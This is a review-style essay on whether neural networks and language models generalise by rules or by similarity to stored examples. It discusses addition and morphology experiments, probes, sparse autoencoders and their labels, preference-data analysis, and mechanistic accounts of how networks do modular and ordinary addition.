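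The choice of measure can't explain why the papers' results differ on learning in the weights. Chan and colleagues' small transformers were completely rule-based, so they would show no exemplar bias on either measure, whereas all the networks that Dasgupta and colleagues trained showed some. The data may be one reason, because two separate blocks of numbers are easy to tell apart, while a network has to learn to detect the sentiment of a review. But the points in a plane were also simple, with two equally easy features, and small networks still showed some exemplar bias there. The other obvious difference is the type of network, since the earlier experiments used no transformers. Separating these explanations would require training both types of network on both types of data.

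Transformers don't always learn rules in their weights either. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with fewer than about 10,000 weights to answer questions about two objects, such as "colour of left" or "shape of right". One of the four questions never appeared in training, though both of its words appeared in other questions. The input always contained the answer, but the networks ended up at or below chance on the missing question. Chan and colleagues' transformers only had to ignore a feature, whereas these had to combine two familiar words in a new way. The training data didn't require this, because a separate lookup table for each of the other three questions would have fitted the data perfectly.

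### A hole in the addition table

Hu and colleagues tested learning in the weights by removing a test case's neighbours from the training data. Accuracy on the test case should fall if the model relies on similar cases, but not if it has learned the rule. They used five tasks: ordinary addition, addition in base 9, addition that wraps around at 113, the formula a + 2b + 3, and a puzzle about working out the numbers of chickens and rabbits from their total heads and legs. For ordinary addition, they removed the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60 and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the rest, which made up more than 95% of all sums and still included every number.

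GPT-2 did well near the edges of the missing square but badly in the middle, where it left what Hu and colleagues call a hole. Similar holes appeared when they moved the square, and in larger models, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. When they shrank the square to a side of 10, GPT-2 got every sum in it right. A model that added by rule should do as well in the middle of the square as near its edges.

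More training could in principle close a hole, as it did for many of the patterns Gray withheld. Hu and colleagues trained a network on wrap-around addition until long after it had fitted its training data. Accuracy on the missing sums rose but stayed far below accuracy on the training sums.

They also trained GPT-2 to write out each step of a sum, digit by digit. It then did much better on large missing squares, and its remaining errors were on sums with a step it had not seen in training. It could add 42 and 43, because the step 4 + 4 = 8 occurs in many other sums. It failed on 47 + 48, which requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column. Every sum with that step lies inside the missing square.

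Hu and colleagues take this as further evidence of case-based reasoning, but that interpretation fits awkwardly with their own definition of a rule-based model. They accept that even people who add by rule must memorise some basic steps, such as 2 + 7 = 9. They call a model rule-based if it needs only a finite set of such steps and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. Column addition needs about 200 steps, one for each pair of digits with a carry and one for each pair without. By that standard, GPT-2 had learned a rule with a few entries missing, although it hadn't learned why 4 + 4 with a carry is one more than 4 + 4 without.

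Failure on longer numbers is a better argument against calling this a rule. After learning to write out sums of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got less than 40% of nine-digit sums right. Hu and colleagues then put a short program for addition in the prompt and trained the model to quote each line as it applied it, which raised accuracy on nine-digit sums to 91.1%. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples of this kind to exceed 95% on twelve-digit sums, and its errors were mostly slips such as dropping a digit. Both models could follow a rule written out for them, although they had not extracted it from examples.

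### Pepulativity or pepulativeness?

English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used this variation to test GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public. They invented 50 adjectives with each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and recorded whether GPT-J gave the "-ity" or the "-ness" noun a higher probability under 12 prompts.

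They then fitted two psychological models to the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text. The first finds rules about the sounds of words, rates their reliability and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The second, the generalized context model, compares a new adjective with all the stored ones. They fitted each model twice, once counting each distinct word a single time and once counting every occurrence. The table gives the percentage of invented adjectives for which each version matched GPT-J's choice.

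| Ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, all occurrences | Exemplars, distinct words | Exemplars, all occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The regular endings can't be used to distinguish rules from exemplars, because all four versions make the same predictions. For the variable endings, the exemplar model that counts every occurrence comes closest to GPT-J. It differs from the rule model on "pepulative". The rule model follows its most reliable rule, which is that adjectives in "-tive" take "-ity". But "pepulative" sounds like "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". The exemplar model therefore chooses "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

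Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J forms these nouns by rule, but the accuracies are too close to support that conclusion. With 50 adjectives per ending, each adjective accounts for two percentage points. The best exemplar model is more accurate than the best rule model by 2.6 points on "-ive" (little more than one adjective) and by 4.6 points on "-ous" (a little over two). Only the difference on "-ous" was statistically significant. When the exemplar model counts distinct words, it does worse than both rule models on both endings, so its success depends as much on how it counts as on storing cases. Even the best version's predictions differ from GPT-J's outputs on about three adjectives in ten.

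Hofmann and colleagues' second argument uses real words. For each of ten endings, they compared nouns that occur more than 100 times in the training text with nouns that occur at most ten times. GPT-J was always more confident about the frequent ones, even for endings that almost never vary, such as "-less". On the theory they dispute, a speaker who has the rule doesn't store its regular products, so the frequency of "carelessness" should make no difference. The result is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular nouns. But a system can store the products of a rule and still apply the rule to new words, much as Hahn and colleagues' students followed a rule about line drawings while remembered drawings affected their speed. GPT-J may therefore still apply a rule to invented adjectives with regular endings.

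GPT-J made a few mistakes that a strict rule about endings would have prevented. Under one prompt it preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although no adjective ending in "-ish" takes "-ity" in its training text. Something other than the ending must have affected those choices.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers about the invented adjectives. The exemplar model that counts distinct words matched people best, which suggests that hearing a word often doesn't make people much more likely to extend its pattern. GPT-4, a later and stronger model than GPT-J, agreed with the majority of speakers on 44% of the "-ive" adjectives and 40% of the "-ous" ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Better language models therefore don't always generalise more like people.

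### Newer language models

All these experiments used models that are now old. No one appears to have published a repeat of the partial-exposure test on the language models of 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether models have continued to become more rule-based as they have grown. Several later experiments provide less direct evidence.

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave language models five examples of a rule that turns one list of digits into another, then asked them to state the rule or apply it to a new list. With lists of three digits, Claude 3.5 gave the right output for 79% of new lists but stated the right rule only 44% of the time. GPT-4o scored 68% and 41%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' correct answers mostly don't depend on finding the rule. Some of the difference may arise because the models have trouble stating rules. In a further test, adding five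 solved problems to the prompt raised the share of correctly stated rules from 46% to 63%, while accuracy on new lists stayed at 76%.

The more informative finding is that models did better when one of the examples was close to the new list. If the rule turns [3, 3, 7] into [10, 10, 7], for instance, that example helps with [3, 4, 7], whose correct output is [11, 11, 7]. Someone who already knew the rule would gain nothing from a similar example.

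Other results are harder to explain by similarity between cases. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task from earlier research on people. The learner sees sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and has to work out which objects an invented word describes. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". Under the second rule, the same object can have the label in one set and lack it in another, so comparing objects one at a time can't work. In earlier studies, models that build hypotheses from logical operators such as "and" and "not" predicted people's answers on this task far better than similarity models did. Loo and colleagues found that language models fit people's answers at least as well as those logical models do. But the language models make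 different predictions from the logical models about which rules people infer, so the fit doesn't show that both use the same logic.

A language model can also do worse than both a rule and simple matching. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) asked models up to GPT-5 to continue sequences from very simple, randomly drawn artificial languages. In one version, each symbol comes with a 0 or a 1 that depends on the symbols so far, such as whether the number of a's is even, and the model has to supply the final 0 or 1. A crude exemplar learner, which finds earlier places where the last few symbols were the same and copies what came next, did better than the language models, even when the models could reason step by step. Poor performance on a rule is therefore not enough to show that a model generalises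 by similarity.

In an analogy problem such as "diary is to person as crown is to…", someone relying on similarity might pick any word close to "crown", whereas someone following the relation looks for a word that relates to "crown" as "person" relates to "diary". Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, collected answers to such problems from six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. People rated the answers of five models slightly higher than human answers, with GPT-5-mini's rated 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale. This advantage came from a better fit to the relation, not from greater similarity to the given words. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, because people had given more of the poor answers.

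Newer models can also apply an unfamiliar rule when it is described in words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o and several open models without giving any example sentences. The rules went against common patterns in ordinary text, but at least one model clearly followed each rule. The experiment doesn't show what a model does when it has only examples. Hu and colleagues relied on the same ability to follow a stated rule when they put a program for addition in the prompt.

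Stated rules may work differently when they are part of the training text. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tests whether models adjust a generalisation such as "airplanes are fast" to the case at hand. A model should treat "fast" as more likely for an airplane with strong engines than for airplanes in general, and less likely for one with broken engines. The smallest model in the Pythia family passed the strong-engine test for 81.9% of its generalisations, but the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 passed for only 49.7%, no better than chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models have memorised the bare sentences. To test the effect of the training text, they trained a small model from scratch on children's stories with added invented groups, such as "pezzdens", who are fast. When the stories repeated the generalisation word for word, the model adjusted it less well to new cases.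 A mixture of plain statements, individual examples and exceptions worked better.

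## How do researchers look for a model's criteria inside it?

In the tests with coloured shapes and addition tables, researchers infer a network's criteria from its answers. They can also read every activation, and change one during a calculation to see how the output changes. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare this study of a network's internals to the change in psychology in the 1960s, when researchers stopped explaining behaviour only by stimulus and response and began to study mental representations. But an activation is just a number with no label, so researchers have to work out what it represents. Most methods for doing this begin with examples.

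### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences such as "The cat meows for dinner" through it and records the activations for each word. She trains the probe to output "noun" for "cat" and "verb" for "meows", while keeping the language model's weights fixed. If the probe labels words in new sentences accurately, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

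Most probes are linear. Like the single unit that sorted stars from circles, they compare a weighted sum with a threshold:

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … > t

The weights v₁, v₂ and so on define a direction in the space of activations, perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. When the researcher defined the property with examples, such as photographs with and without stripes, this direction is called a concept activation vector.

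A probe therefore turns labelled examples into a criterion, but comparison with prototypes can give the same one. Suppose the average activations are (4, 2) for striped photographs and (0, 0) for the others. A new photograph with activations (a₁, a₂) is closer to the striped average exactly when 2a₁ + a₂ > 5, which is a linear probe with weights 2 and 1. A successful linear probe is no evidence that the network identifies stripes by a rule rather than by likeness to a typical case.

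A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information. When the weight on the second feature (X or W) is 0, that feature has no effect on the star-and-circle unit. But if the unit's two inputs are the activations of an earlier layer, a probe on that layer will still detect X and W perfectly.

Probes with several layers can detect properties that linear ones miss, such as whether two digits are the same. However, a powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of a language model trained to write captions from the activations of a fixed image network. The language model is formally a probe, but nobody would conclude from its captions that the image network represents English grammar.

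Researchers can also work back from a direction to training examples. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far each training example pushed a network along a chosen direction, such as one for "evil" answers. Influence functions, the more usual technique, start from a single output and tend to return training texts with similar wording. The fastest version of Kowal and colleagues' method only measures how far each example's activation lies along the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,161 seconds for influence functions. The direction specifies the respect in which the examples found are similar, as Goodman demanded.

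### Changing an activation

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by intervening on the activations that carry it. In ablation, they set an activation to zero or to its average value. The star-and-circle unit had two settings that fitted the training cases, one with a weight of 0 on the second feature and one with a weight of 10. For BW, both give a total of +5, a circle. Setting the second activation to zero tells them apart, because the total stays at +5 when the weight is 0 but drops to −5, a star, when the weight is 10.

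In this example, zero happens to be the code for X. In a large network, zero may be a value that no ordinary input produces, and the output may change simply because the activations have become abnormal. Patching reduces this problem by copying in activations from another input. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace part of what the model has computed for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French, which shows that the replaced part carries the country but not the language.

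Ablation can also miss information that a network does use. Suppose a unit receives two copies of the first feature, each with a weight of 10, and has a constant of −5. For B the total is +15. Removing either copy leaves +5, so the answer stays the same, and someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

An intervention tests a criterion that a researcher already has in mind. This test is close to Hahn and Chater's requirement that a stored rule must affect what the learner does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match. Only interventions and direct inspection can show that the steps match, and researchers combine many interventions to find circuits such as those for arithmetic.

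### Features without names

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, find features without a list to start from. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few at a time. An SAE is a small separate network that turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds x as a sum of directions:

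x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute z, to minimise

average of |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second is a penalty that pushes the entries of z towards zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the penalty and fix how many entries can be active.

Each position in z, with its direction, is an SAE feature. A feature is active when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold, so it has the form of a linear probe, but nobody chose what it detects. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the SAE turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

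Researchers name a feature after they have found it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to automate the naming. A program runs 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text through the model and records where each feature is active. A second language model then reads 40 short passages that activated the feature and writes a description. One feature was active on "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the second model described it as active on words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

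So the label is a rule that one language model infers from exemplars, and many rules fit any set of exemplars. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. One feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but new sentences written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, such examples fit both descriptions, and the labelling model chose the wrong one.

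Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow, while labels based on a wide range of examples can be too vague. *DECODE* (2026) reports that different labelling models often contradict each other about the same feature, and there is no correct answer to check them against.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. They therefore also score labels by altering the feature and measuring how well the label fits the text the model then writes.

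### How well do the labels predict?

The usual test gives the label to another language model, the scorer, which predicts where the feature is active in new text. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, the scorer reads 100 passages, half of which activate the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated several such tests with different texts, samples and labelling models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored results from tests in which the scorer reads passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the label. Chen also had a scorer predict how strongly features activate on each word of ordinary text.

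| Study | What the score measures | Score with the label | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Share of passages classified correctly | 0.90 | 0.50 by guessing |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Ranking of active above inactive passages | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.50 by guessing |
| Chen, marked words | Accuracy, averaged over active and inactive passages | 0.84 | 0.97 for a rule that ignores the label |
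| Chen, ordinary text | Correlation with the feature's true strength | 0.33 | 0.01 with another feature's label |

Even a score of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because half the test passages activate the feature, while Paulo and colleagues put the share in ordinary text at less than 0.01%. Given 10,000 passages with one active one, a scorer that was right about 90% of both active and inactive passages would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

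Chen's rule that ignores the label works because the test's designers gave inactive passages more marked words than active ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A program that knows how many marks the inactive passages carry can pick them out by counting. Chen found no sign that the two language models used as scorers followed this shortcut, but a score that counting can beat is weak evidence that a label is good. The test on ordinary text is more informative, and it shows that the labels carry information about the features, though a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in strength.

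Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of text, sample, labelling model and wording together affected label scores more than the type of SAE did. On three of their four measures, the ten best-labelled features in one random sample of examples did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. If a researcher picks out a feature because its label scored well, that score may be due to which examples happened to be sampled.

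*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by including passages in which the feature being tested is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Similarly, geese would be a harder test for Johnny than elephants.

### Are the features criteria?

A label could also be wrong because no simple condition describes when the feature is active. Suppose a model represents every bird with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for swans, so that a swan is (1, 1). An SAE could learn one feature for birds and another for what is special about swans. Both would be active for a swan, with a total strength of 2. Or it could learn the bird feature and a second feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), in which case a swan needs only the second feature, at a strength of 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the swan exactly, but the penalty on total strength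 favours the second. The bird feature's strongest examples would then be robins, ducks and geese, and a labelling model would label it "birds" even though it is inactive for swans.

Researchers call this feature absorption, and Korznikov and colleagues list it among several documented faults of SAEs. A larger SAE may also split one broad feature into narrower ones. Van der Ben and colleagues note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features. The criteria a researcher finds therefore depend partly on which SAE they use. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that, among small SAEs, those that captured more of the information in the activations tended to have features that were less limited to a single meaning (a rank correlation of −0.66).

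Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. A model could represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE might cover the circle with several features, each active on one stretch of it, and someone reading their labels could miss that Sunday lies next to Monday. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) found geometric structure behind how a language model performs a counting task.

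Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 directions, and each data point was a list of 100 numbers made by adding up about 20 of them. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, while reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth type recovered 43%. So an SAE can rebuild activations well without finding most of the features that produced them.

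They also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping each direction close to a random starting point, with a cosine of at least 0.8, where 1 is the same direction. The labels of these features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and patching worked equally well (0.73 and 0.72). Two random directions among 2,304 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a feature could stay within the limit and still move a long way towards something meaningful. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the patching score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. That is still high for random directions, so a good patching score can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

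If a researcher already knows which concept she is looking for, a plain probe may work as well as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on SAE features with simpler methods, and van der Ben and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs do not consistently perform better.

People who use SAEs mostly reply that these tests set the wrong standard. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still described SAEs as a valuable tool. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats them as a way to find patterns in data. It cites earlier work in which the feature "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted that readers would engage with a news story. For this purpose, a label only has to suggest a hypothesis,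 which the researcher can then test in other ways. This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but a researcher who wants to know which criteria a network applies still has to test those hypotheses.

### Descriptions straight from activations

Newer methods don't guess a feature's label from example passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that such labels describe what the passages have in common rather than what the feature represents. They instead insert the feature's direction into a language model trained to describe directions in words. In one layer, their largest model's labels agreed with existing ones for 56% of a random sample of features whose existing labels had passed a strict quality check. In a much later layer, agreement was about 25%. But the model was trained on labels that other models had inferred from passages, so it may repeat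 those models' mistakes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which need no existing labels. One language model turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the two models only for rebuilding the activation accurately, but Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also became more informative.

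In one test, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The language model Qwen3-8B judged attributes of the writers, such as their native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts, under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The activations evidently held information that the model did not report when asked directly. As with a probe, this doesn't show that the model used the information for anything else. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can be specific enough to pick out an activation without explaining what the activation does.

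### What were people voting for?

Researchers also use these methods to recover criteria that people apply without stating them. Companies train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers to a prompt. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so no one has to write down what makes an answer better.

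In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven such datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained an SAE with only 32 features on the differences. About four features were active for any pair. GPT-5 labelled each feature using five pairs in which that feature was strong. Another model then applied the labels to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept only the labels that reliably matched their features. They then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for the answer's length.

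| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model, which can use anything in the text, scored 0.766. A short list of criteria therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some people had also explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

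The sustainability result shows how easily a reader could misinterpret such a criterion. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so people were probably voting against off-topic answers. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including where a user has asked about it.

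Movva and colleagues stress that their features are correlated with people's choices and may not have caused them, but they did test how the refusal feature affects a reward model. On LMArena, people often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs of answers where this feature was strongest, then retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), so these pairs had caused much of the problem. Its other abilities did not suffer.

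This method describes the data, but a reward model trained on that data may apply other criteria. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models rely heavily on an answer's length and on whether it complies with the request. In a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the reward models also detected which model had written an answer. *SparseRM* (2025) uses SAE features of a language model's activations to predict preferences. Of the ten features most relevant to a preference for truthful answers, only four had labels directly related to whether a statement is correct.

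Other methods start from words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* has a language model condense a set of choices into written principles, then tests whether a model that reads the principles can reproduce the choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options. They grouped the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth, and found a direction for each. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, a preference model predicted new choices better when it learned along these dimensions than along random ones. Letting people correct what the model had inferred about them could improve its predictions further. Corrections add evidence that past choices don't provide, because people can reject a criterion that fits their choices but wasn't their reason.

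All these methods assume that people have fairly stable criteria. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's judgments in two datasets were systematically inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful, so the criterion a researcher recovers for those prompts will depend on whose answers she keeps.

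## Do networks that do arithmetic contain a rule or many partial matches?

It is easier to check a description of what a network is doing in arithmetic than in tasks where nobody knows the right description. Researchers know the rule for addition, can test a network on every sum in a given range, and can work out beforehand what its activations should look like if it uses a particular method. Several groups have traced how networks add, and their accounts sound very different. Some describe points moving around a circle or a helix, while others describe a loose collection of narrow tricks.

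### Adding on a clock face

On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They gave it the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late shift from memorising to generalising grokking.

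The trained network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, so adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of the way round. The network combines the points for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

This gives the point for a + b. The network then scores each possible answer c:

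cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

On a single circle, the right answer scores 1, the highest possible value, but some wrong answers score almost as high. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, and the wrong answer 15 is eight steps further on. When k is 14, eight steps go 112/113 of the way round the circle, so 15 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle where k is 35, 15 scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets about 1.4.

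Ablation supports this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly made the network worse, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with formulas that each used sines and cosines of a single frequency, and accuracy did not change.

They could then follow the circles through training. The network memorised during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the circuit for the circles, although its performance on new sums hardly changed. That performance jumped in a third phase, when the network lost what it had memorised. The cause appears to be weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the circles can produce the answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without this penalty or a similar one, the networks did not grok. Barez and colleagues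 describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and report that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising.

The finished network looks like a clear case of a rule, because only the total affects its answer. The sums 100 + 20 and 60 + 60, for example, lead to the same point on every circle. The last step is a similarity comparison, in which the network scores each possible answer c by the dot product of the point for a + b with the point for c. But this compares the result with possible answers, not with sums the network has seen. Hu and colleagues found, however, that such networks do much worse when a whole block of neighbouring sums is missing from their training data.

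### A second method with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and found a second method. An ordinary transformer's attention mechanism, which is unrelated to the attention weights in psychological models, sets how much each piece of the input contributes. Attention lets the network multiply two activations together, as the trigonometric identities require. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network they examined learned to use the midpoint between a and b instead.

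On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices. It fails for numbers on opposite sides of the face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the method is still unreliable for nearly opposite pairs. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

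Both kinds of network get every sum right, but damaging them can show which is which. Hahn and Chater expected much the same of processes that give the same answers by different routes. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on that difference, which is irrelevant to the sum.

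Many networks used neither method in its pure form. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in almost perfect circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not settle how those networks add.

### A bag of heuristics

These small networks only did addition. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a less tidy conclusion about four of them, including Llama3-8B. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 units in each later layer were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

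Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it favours 158 along with 30 other numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the other types, which respond to remainders (such as whether a number is even), patterns of digits or two equal numbers, or favour a small set of results in division. The correct answer gets the highest score because many units each add a little to it, and no unit identifies the answer alone.

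Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units in Llama3-8B to at least one pattern, then ablated all the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant units, on average, than problems it got right, but those units gave the right answer slightly less total support.

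In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually during training. The researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism, the way the circles did in grokking, but they only looked at stages where the model could already do arithmetic well. They conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

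The word "bag" may partly reflect how the researchers described the units. They looked for patterns that a person would recognise, and counted a match when the problems that activated a unit overlapped by more than 60% with those that fitted the pattern. A unit could count as a range detector by this test and still be part of something more systematic.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a system in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3.1-8B. They propose that a model represents a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The line and a circle together make a helix. On the circle of 10, the number 36 has the same position as 6 and 16, so this circle gives the last digit. On the circle of 100, the number 36 is close to 35 and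 37, so this circle gives its approximate size.

To test this, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and patched in various versions of the right one. The table shows how much each version raised the score of the right answer.

| What the researchers patched in | Addition | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The full set of activations | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| A reconstruction from the helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
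| The directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| A reconstruction from a polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 |

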